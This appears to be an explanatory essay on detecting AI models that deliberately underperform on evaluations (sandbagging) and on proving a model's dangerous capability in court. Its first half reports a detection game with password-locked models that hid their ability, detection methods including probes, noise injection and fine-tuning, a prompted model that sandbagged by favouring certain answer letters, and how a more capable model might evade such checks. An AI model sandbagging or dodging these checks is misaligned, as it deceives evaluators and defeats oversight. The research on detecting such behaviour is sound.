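The blue team began by reading the models' answers, with help from AI tools. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's mistakes, which looked just like those of a genuinely weaker model. The tools did flag many answers and scores from honest models. One tool wrongly suggested that Baobab, which scored 49.9% on the science questions, had aimed for a result that was neither too weak nor too strong.

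The team then tried to raise the models' scores with different prompts, including some that should have made no difference, such as Bible verses. Honest models sometimes improved as much as the sandbaggers did, and Cedar improved less than honest Yew. The prompts did raise Oak's hacking score by eight percentage points, which is why the team was right about Oak at first. But the team never found a reliable way to tell whether an improvement was a sign of sandbagging.

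The most successful method in phase one was a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal signals while it works. The team trained the probes on the difference between a model's signals when it played an honest character and when it played a dishonest one. The probes correctly detected deception across many tasks on Cedar, but Baobab's double negatives triggered false alarms. They failed on Oak, where their readings were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when the researchers had unlocked it. The team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried probes designed specifically for sandbagging, which performed about as well.

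Taylor and colleagues also tried noise injection, which means making small random changes to a model's internal numbers. This makes most honest models worse, but Tice and colleagues found in 2024 that it can improve a sandbagging model, perhaps because the noise disrupts the deliberate failure more than the underlying ability. In Taylor and colleagues' follow-up, the best score with noise averaged 1.094 times the normal score on tasks where a model was sandbagging, and 1.038 times on tasks where it performed well. The results varied too much from task to task for a tester to identify a sandbagger from this difference.

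Noise had a much larger effect on models that researchers had told to sandbag, roughly doubling their scores. A detector that works on a model following instructions may therefore fail on one that sandbags because of its training. Claims about how well a detector works mean little without a description of the models it was tested on.

Extra training worked best. The blue team trained each suspect model repeatedly on one correct solution by a stronger model. This recovered all of Cedar's hidden ability on a task, and Cedar's gains matched the amounts by which it had been sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises, but when Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

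That result also shows why the method is poor at proving deceit. Oak's sandbagging accounted for only 13 of the 35 points. The rest presumably came from better elicitation or what Oak had learned from the example. Honest models improved too. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, which kept the blue team convinced that it was cheating. In noughts and crosses, several models rose to nearly 100% because the computer opponent always played the same way, so the models could win by copying the moves in the example.

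Two variations were less useful. Training on one kind of task brought out Cedar's ability on other kinds, but had no effect on Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests raised no scores and lowered most.

Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to remove possible sandbagging before measuring a model, without first trying to prove that it exists. If Heron's score rises from 46 to 62 after training on one solved task, Larkfield's staff may never learn whether Heron had been underperforming on purpose or had just needed an example, but they would know that an attacker who can retrain Heron could get 62. That is usually enough to decide whether the model is dangerous, but much less help in deciding whether a person or the model had lied.

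This advice depends on having a correct answer to train on. There may be none for open-ended research, where the threshold for automated AI research would apply. A model might also perform well during training and fail again afterwards. Taylor and colleagues add that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being deliberately trained to. With ten models across both games and only one blue team, they couldn't calculate reliable error rates for any method.

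The red team had trained Cedar and Oak to fail without thinking about it, so the models' reasoning showed no sign of sandbagging. A model that had to plan its own sandbagging might reveal it in its reasoning, as some did in Apollo's tests. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that let people oversee AI models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

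### Scores too low to be guesses

Psychologists have an older method for detecting faked illness. They give a multiple-choice test to a patient who claims to have lost his memory. A patient who has really forgotten everything will be right about as often as someone guessing, so one who does much worse probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

The same arithmetic applies to a model. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four choices each. A model that knows nothing and guesses at random will get 25 right on average. The chance that it gets exactly *k* right is

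C(100, *k*) × 0.25<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.75<sup>100 − *k*</sup>,

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 100. Adding this up for every score from 0 to 12 gives about 0.001. So if a model gets only 12 right, either something with a probability of about one in a thousand has happened or the model isn't guessing at random.

The test can't catch a model that sandbags moderately. A model that could get 80 right but deliberately gets 40 still scores well above the 25 expected from guessing. A very low score doesn't always mean that a model is sandbagging. If testers check 1,000 models that really are guessing, about one would score 12 or less by luck. A low score could also come from an error in the answer key or a bug in the marking software.

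Cacioli tried this test on the three small models, using questions with ten choices, so that guessing would score 10%. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. Even when told to underperform, no model scored significantly below 10% in any subject. The lowest score was Llama-3-8B's 15.6% in law.

Qwen was able to avoid right answers. When Cacioli told it to pick the answer least likely to be correct, its score in economics fell to 2.4%. But the instruction to do badly had little effect on Qwen or the third model, Phi-3.5-mini.

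Llama did respond to the instruction to do worse, but in a way that the test could not detect. It chose option E 32% of the time and option F 26% of the time, regardless of which option was correct. In physics, this raised its score by 33 percentage points on questions whose correct answer was E.

The order of the options might have caused this pattern, for example if the question writers tended to make option E a tempting wrong answer. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) therefore repeated the experiment with the options rotated. Llama chose E about half the time in both versions. With the options rotated, it was right on 72% of questions when the answer was at E and on 4% when it was at A. When it answered honestly, it scored 38%.

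That study's main planned test was inconclusive. It required Llama to choose the same letter before and after the rotation on more than half of the questions, and Llama did so on only 37%. Llama's overall preference for certain letters was stable, but the letter it chose for a particular question often changed.

These results suggest that counting how often a model chooses each letter would be an easy additional check. A tester who saw that half of Llama's answers were E would know that something was wrong, even though its total score was above chance. The evidence for this check comes from one small model, because Qwen and Phi again mostly ignored the instruction. Nobody knows how often the check would give a false alarm, since a model might also favour one letter when a prompt puts it under pressure. A more capable model could avoid detection by spreading its wrong answers evenly across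 the letters.

Both checks suit multiple-choice tests, such as those of virology knowledge, but they would not work on Heron's hacking tasks, which have no answer options and which a model could almost never solve by guessing.

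## Proving in court that the line was crossed

Suppose a prosecutor charges Larkfield under a statute against releasing a model that can break into well-defended networks without human help. Larkfield admits releasing Heron but pleads not guilty. The prosecutor has Larkfield's score of 46 and the university group's score of 83, and must still convince a jury that Heron had this capability on the day it went on sale, regardless of what Larkfield's managers knew.

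### Which model, which ability, which day

Companies keep changing models after releasing them. In four months Larkfield may have trained Heron further, rewritten the hidden instructions that accompany each customer's request, or loosened a filter. The university group's result of 83 may come from a different version from the one in the charge. To rule this out, the prosecutor needs the file that Larkfield released and proof that nobody has altered it. Engineers can check this with a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone alters a single digit, but only if somebody recorded the hash at release. If the charge concerns the product that customers used, the prosecutor also needs the instructions and filters.

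Next, the prosecutor has to define "well-defended" specifically enough for an expert to build a test network, perhaps one with up-to-date software, strong passwords and a working alarm. The test should also use new tasks, because solutions to Larkfield's original 100 may have appeared online since the release, and Heron could look them up if it has web access.

Suppose the prosecution's expert builds 40 new networks and tests the release-day version of Heron on them, using only tools that existed that day. The judge rules that a model "can" break into such networks if it would succeed against more than half of them. Heron gets into 24 of the 40.

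### Twenty-four networks out of forty

Heron's score of 60% is above the line, but 40 networks are a small sample. If they are a random selection of all networks of this kind, the 95% interval for Heron's real success rate runs from about 45% to 74%. (This uses Wilson's method, which suits small samples better than the simpler formula for a margin of error.)

A model that would succeed against exactly half of all such networks is just on the legal side. The chance that it would get into 24 or more out of 40 is

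[C(40, 24) + C(40, 25) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.13.

So a lawful model could do this well about one time in eight.

It would be wrong to tell the jury that there is therefore only a 13% chance that Heron was lawful, a common mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose one in ten models like Heron succeeds 60% of the time and the other nine succeed 45% of the time. A result of 24 out of 40 is about six times as likely from one of the stronger models, but there are nine times as many weaker ones, so the chance that a model with this result is over the line is only about 40%.

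An English case shows how much damage such mistakes can do. In 1999 a jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician had testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He got this figure by squaring 1 in 8,543, which treated the deaths as independent, although brothers can share a medical weakness. Jurors could also easily have mistaken the figure for the chance that she was innocent. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results, but it thought the statistic alone would probably have been enough.

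Testing Heron on more networks would remove most of the statistical doubt about it. If it got into 240 out of 400, the interval would narrow to 55–65%, and a model exactly on the line would do that well only about four times in 100,000.

The expert could repeat the paediatrician's error here by treating related results as independent. Building 400 separate networks is expensive, so the expert might design 40 and make ten variations of each. If Heron's results on variations of the same design have a correlation of 0.5, the 400 networks provide about as much information as 73 independent ones (400 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). The interval would then run from about 49% to 70%, which again includes the line.

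The jury also needs to know how many tests the prosecution ran. If a model were exactly on the line and five experts each tested it against 40 networks, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them got 24 or more. American and English prosecutors must disclose results that help the defence, so Larkfield should learn about the other four tests. A registered test plan would help both sides, because neither could choose its favourite result afterwards.

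### Whether the tasks measure the danger

If none of the four hundred networks has a security team watching for intruders, the test measures how well Heron attacks unmonitored networks. Adding more networks of the same kind would only make that measurement more precise.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a task proves a model has at least that ability, and that testers can predict how it will do on other tasks from the same set. But it's much less clear how an ability shown in one setting will carry over to another.

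The prosecutor would need a different kind of evidence to close this gap. She could give the same 40 networks to professional security testers whose record against real companies is known. If testers who break into more than half of the networks usually succeed in real work, and those who break into fewer usually fail, the test has some connection with the danger. Larkfield could reply that people and models fail for different reasons. A person who can break into a practice network can usually also notice an alarm, while Heron might not. Letting Heron attack real networks with their owners' consent would provide better evidence, but few hospitals would agree.

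A legislature could avoid arguments about success rates by making a single success enough to cross the threshold. The prosecutor would then need only one well-documented break-in, which the jury could follow step by step. But a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would count as dangerous, unless the statute also required success within a stated number of attempts and without setting off an alarm.

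### Proving that a model helps people do harm

Heron's statute concerns what a model can do on its own, but weapons thresholds usually concern uplift, which is how much the model helps people. The prosecutor therefore has to compare people who have the model with people who don't. The largest public experiment to make this comparison in a physical laboratory shows how hard it is.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was a type that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and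 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from.

The main outcome was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but with so few successes the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have had any effect from cutting novices' chances by about three-quarters to multiplying them by about 2.6.

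Other results slightly favoured the AI group, which had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. Cells were grown by 69% of its members and 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When they combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it helped at all.

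Suppose a statute banned models that "materially increase" a novice's chance of making a virus. A jury could reasonably infer from this trial that the models of mid-2025 probably helped a little. An 85.5% probability that they helped might be enough in a civil case, but it should not satisfy a criminal jury. Some help also isn't necessarily a material increase. If "material" meant doubling the success rate, the published range suggests only about a 13% chance that the models did so.

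The trial would not clear a developer either. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had. The trial also did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, so more practised users might have gained more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

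Even if the trial had found a large benefit, a prosecutor could not have used it to show which company's model was responsible. Participants could switch freely between three companies' models, and two newer models were added partway through. A criminal case would need a trial of the defendant's model alone. That could take months, and customers might have moved on to its successor by then.

Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 asked participants only to write plans. Such trials are quicker to run and easier to repeat with more people. But participants in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because laboratory work depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. A defence lawyer would ask why the jury should accept a written plan as evidence of what someone could do in a laboratory.

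### Abilities that appear later and models that disappear

The university group found Heron's ability four months after the release. If it used a method published in the third month, the group's score does not prove what anyone could have got Heron to do on release day.

The prosecution's expert can use the tools that were available on release day, since programmers' archives usually record when each version appeared. It is harder to recreate what people knew then. An expert who has read the university group's paper knows which approach works and may steer Heron towards it without meaning to. A fairer test would give the release-day tools to people who have not seen the later work and let them try for as long as a competent attacker would have. If they also got Heron into most of the networks, Larkfield would struggle to argue that the result depended on hindsight.

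Drink-driving law deals with a similar gap in time. British police usually take a breath or blood sample some time after the driver has stopped. The court must assume that the driver had at least as much alcohol in the blood while driving, unless the driver proves that they drank more afterwards and that this put them over the limit. Parliament could likewise make courts assume that an ability found within six months of a model's release was there from the start, but this would be fair only if the late test used methods available at release. Alcohol levels generally fall over time, so a late sample usually favours the driver, whereas methods for drawing out a model's ability improve, so a late test favours the prosecution. If the test did use the old methods, the prosecution would hardly need the assumption.

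Sometimes nobody will be able to rerun the 46. Larkfield may have deleted the release-day version to save storage, or kept the model but lost the software that ran it. The jury would then have only old logs and witnesses' memories.

On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memorandum instructing US prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did and of the human instructions, decisions and warnings around it (Robinson 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*). The memorandum mentions arrangements under which an AI provider stores no prompts or answers. But it creates no new duty to keep records, so a company would not be breaking the law merely because it had never kept them.

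Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary could order a company to preserve specified data or systems unaltered. That would work once officials suspect something, but Larkfield might have deleted the old Heron months earlier. The draft also makes an exception to the rule that a court must destroy a forbidden model after a conviction, so that investigators can keep it as evidence. Without the model to test, a defendant would find it almost impossible to challenge the original result on appeal.

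Requiring developers to keep every released version of a model, with its instructions, filters and the software that runs it, would be a cheap improvement, because even a very large model fits on a few hard drives. In the US, anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation already risks up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors have to prove that purpose. If the law set a fixed period for keeping released models, failing to keep one would be an offence without proof of intent to obstruct.

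### Getting an expert's opinion before the jury

In American federal courts, the judge decides which experts the jury hears. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side calling an expert to show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone has tested a method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and how widely experts accept it.

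Many judges left weaknesses in these areas for the jury to weigh. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), an account by the reporter of the committee that revised the rule, explains that the new text requires the judge to find each condition "more likely than not" met before the expert testifies. This is a standard for admitting evidence. The prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a jury can hear about Heron's 24 networks and properly acquit.

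The committee also worried about experts who claim too much. The reporter had found overstatement by forensic experts in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases. An official note now advises judges to obtain an estimate of a method's error rate where possible, and forensic experts not to claim complete certainty when their method is subjective. The prosecution's expert could therefore tell the jury that Heron got into 24 of 40 networks and explain the interval, but the test would not support a claim that Heron could certainly break into a real hospital.

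An expert would have more trouble testifying that Heron had sandbagged, because the UK detection contest produced no reliable error rates for any method. A judge might admit the high score from the later test but exclude the expert's opinion about why the earlier score was low.

Rule 702 applies to both sides. If Larkfield wants to rely on its four-day test, it must show that the method was reliable, and the judge could ask about the dropped connections. But *Daubert* leaves room for argument. The reporter notes that there is "language in Daubert for everyone", since the Court told judges to act as gatekeepers but also described cross-examination as the remedy for shaky evidence. Some state courts, including New York's, still ask mainly whether experts in the field generally accept the method. AI testers disagree about which tools to use, so this test could be hard to meet.

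English judges have more discretion. The Law Commission proposed a statutory reliability test in 2011, but the government preferred to put similar factors into court rules and guidance. Judges may consider the quality of the data, the margin of uncertainty and whether the expert has taken account of other opinions. Experts also owe a duty to the court that overrides their duty to the side that pays them. In *R v Dlugosz* (2013), the Court of Appeal allowed experts to give an opinion about mixed DNA samples without a statistical probability, provided the jury understood the limits. An English court might similarly hear an experienced security tester's opinion of Heron even if the opinion had no known error rate.

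Using AI to mark the tests creates a further difficulty. Suppose the prosecution's expert uses another model to read thousands of pages of logs and decide which of Heron's attacks succeeded. The record of Heron's commands is like a recording of an event, but the second model's verdict is more like an opinion, and nobody can cross-examine a model. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that Rule 702 covers AI output when a testifying expert relies on it, but does not clearly cover output that a party offers without an expert. The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to fill that gap, then rewrote it after mixed public comments and put off a decision. The draft would normally require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards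 shelving the judiciary's wider AI project. A careful prosecutor would have a person check the model's marking whatever happens to the rule.

### Presumptions and reversed burdens

If proof is this difficult, a legislature may be tempted to make it easier, for example by telling juries to presume that a model has the forbidden ability if it scores above 50% on an official test.

The US Constitution limits this approach. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the defendant admitted killing a woman but denied doing so purposely or knowingly. The judge told the jury that "the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because jurors could have thought that they had to infer intent from the act, or that the defendant had to disprove it. A rule that made the jury treat Heron's score as proof of its ability would have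 the same defect.

Courts might uphold a weaker rule that lets jurors infer Heron's ability from an official score but leaves them free to reject the inference. In *Ulster County Court v. Allen*, also from 1979, the Court let a jury infer that people in a car possessed the handguns found in it, because the jury could reject the inference and it made sense on the facts. Such a rule would give the prosecutor little beyond what an expert could already argue, although jurors may give more weight to a test that the legislature has approved.

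Congress could avoid the presumption by making it a crime to release a model that scores above 50% on a specified test. The prosecution would then have to prove the score itself. This is constitutionally safer, but a developer could be guilty because of an unlucky sample. A model whose real success rate is 45% would get into more than half of 40 networks about one time in five. Congress could reduce this risk by using many more networks, or by setting the criminal score well above the level it considers dangerous.

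British courts ask whether a reversed burden of proof is proportionate. In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the defendant had been in charge of a parked car while over the alcohol limit. He had a defence if he could prove there was no likelihood of his driving while still over the limit. The House of Lords accepted this burden, partly because the driver knew best what he intended to do. In a case decided at the same time, about membership of a banned terrorist organisation, it held that the defendant only had to raise his defence with some evidence, and the prosecution then had to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. The driving offence carried up to three months in prison and the terrorism offence up to ten years.

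ControlAI's draft reverses the burden of proof by presuming a substantial risk and by requiring individuals to prove their defence. Larkfield knows more than the prosecution about how it trained and tested Heron, which is the argument that succeeded in Sheldrake's case. But it may know no more than anyone else about whether Heron was close to superintelligence. With a life sentence at stake, a British court would probably require a defendant only to produce some evidence on these points.

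A reversed burden of proof is easier to defend when it concerns the company's own conduct and the penalty is a fine. A court can reasonably expect Larkfield to prove that it ran a required test, because Larkfield should have the records. Expecting it to prove that nobody will ever get Heron to break into a network would be unreasonable, since no amount of testing could establish that.

### Making the company hand over its tests

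Larkfield's files may contain better evidence than any new experiment. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves, but the Supreme Court has refused since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) to extend this privilege to companies. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it required a businessman to hand over his companies' records even though they might incriminate him personally. Prosecutors could not tell the jury that he had handed them over.

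A court could therefore order Larkfield to hand over every log and message about Heron's tests. The engineer who gave the warning could refuse to answer questions if the answers might be self-incriminating, but could not withhold the company's copy of the email.

It is less certain that a court could make Larkfield create new evidence, for example by running Heron with better tools. In 2016 Apple resisted an order to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's phone, and the government dropped the case after getting into the phone another way. A statute that clearly required companies to retest their models on demand would help prosecutors.

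Companies in England can use the privilege against self-incrimination, but it generally does not protect documents that already exist. People who have to answer an inspector's questions have more protection. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found a trial unfair because prosecutors had used answers that the law had required a former Guinness chief executive to give. The court distinguished such answers from documents and blood samples, which exist independently of what the suspect chooses to say. ControlAI's draft lets inspectors demand explanations and lets prosecutors use information gathered under the Act. A British court would probably exclude an engineer's compelled explanations from that engineer's trial but admit Heron's logs.

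Larkfield might also ask its lawyers to commission the most worrying tests and then claim that the reports are confidential legal advice. American law protects communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts, and a dispute over what is protected could delay a case for months. This claim is much harder to make if the law requires the test and specifies who must receive the result.

### Evidence the defendant did not make

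A prosecutor would rather not depend on the defendant's tests. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft called for governments to test the most advanced models before release and wrote that "it is time to make that testing mandatory". These tests would be in addition to companies' own tests and reviews by qualified outsiders. Microsoft sells AI itself, so its support is some evidence that large companies could accept such a rule.

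Pre-release testing would solve the problem of dates, because officials would have a score, a set of tools and a copy of the model from before the release, and nobody would have to reconstruct them for a trial. State testers can also use secret information about real threats, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives as a reason for government evaluations.

But the tests would have to meet a court's standards. When the US government's AI testing centre began voluntary evaluations, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear which standards the centre would use. A judge can't assess the reliability of an unspecified method. American defendants also have a right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use laboratory certificates alone to prove that a powder was cocaine, and that the analysts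 had to testify. The official who tested Heron would likewise have to answer Larkfield's questions about the tools, the failed runs and the marking.

That is a problem for hidden inspection tests, which lose some of their value once the defendant has seen them. American judges can sometimes replace secret evidence with a summary. English judges can let prosecutors withhold sensitive material that would help the defence, but only if the trial will still be fair. Otherwise the prosecution has to disclose the material or drop the case. Inspectors could plan for this by preparing two comparable sets of networks. They would keep one set secret and use it to decide whether a case was worth bringing, then prove the case with the other set, which they could show to Larkfield afterwards.

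Outside auditors are about to become more common. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies are also to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditor's task is "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan notes that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. No means of enforcing the accord has been announced, and President Trump described it as "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

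An auditor hired on these terms could still become an important witness. If the auditor warned Larkfield in writing that Heron's tests were too short, the company could not easily deny knowing it. But the companies choose the auditors, as the Gujarat factories did, and a contract might let Larkfield decide what the auditor sees. California has a firmer model in SB 53, which relies on developers to disclose evidence about risks but gives government bodies the power to verify it (Ziosi 2026, *Trust but Verify*). To be useful in a trial, an auditor would need a right to see raw logs, a duty to keep copies and permission to give them to prosecutors.

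Whistleblowers can reveal who decided what and why, which tests cannot. Duball describes New York Times reporting, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives pressed for faster testing and that staff concerns about security went unheeded months before the attack on Hugging Face. Emails like these would be good evidence of recklessness. ControlAI's draft would require anonymous reporting channels and grant immunity to people who report in good faith and have taken reasonable steps to prevent a breach. An anonymous tip can start an investigation, but someone will usually have to explain the documents in court.

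Each source needs different access, and sandbagging limits each in a different way.

| Source | Access it needs | What it could prove | What sandbagging can still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before release | The release version without filters, and permission to retrain it | Heron's ability on release day | An ability that retraining fails to bring out |
| Hidden inspection test | The version in use, privacy from the developer, and permission to retrain | That Heron does well on tasks Larkfield could not prepare for | Any ability behind a password lock, if inspectors cannot retrain |
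| Outside auditor | Raw logs, training records, budgets and staff | That Larkfield tested poorly or trained Heron to fail | A model's own underperformance that left no signs in the records |
| Whistleblower | Knowledge of decisions, and documents that support it | What managers knew and ordered | Anything that the staff did not know |
| University group | A downloadable copy, or an account with enough use allowed | What Heron can do in outsiders' hands | An ability that the public version conceals |

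Sandbagging helps a defendant mainly by preventing anyone from finding the ability. Once Heron has broken into the networks under controlled conditions, its earlier failures do not rebut the claim that it can, though they may still show that Larkfield did not know this.

If the testers had to retrain Heron to get that result, Larkfield will say that they taught it to hack. The expert can test that claim by giving the same training to a similar model that is known to be weak. If that model still gets into only five of the 40 networks while Heron gets into 24, the training is unlikely to be the main reason for Heron's success. If the weaker model gets into 20, the prosecution has probably lost its best evidence.
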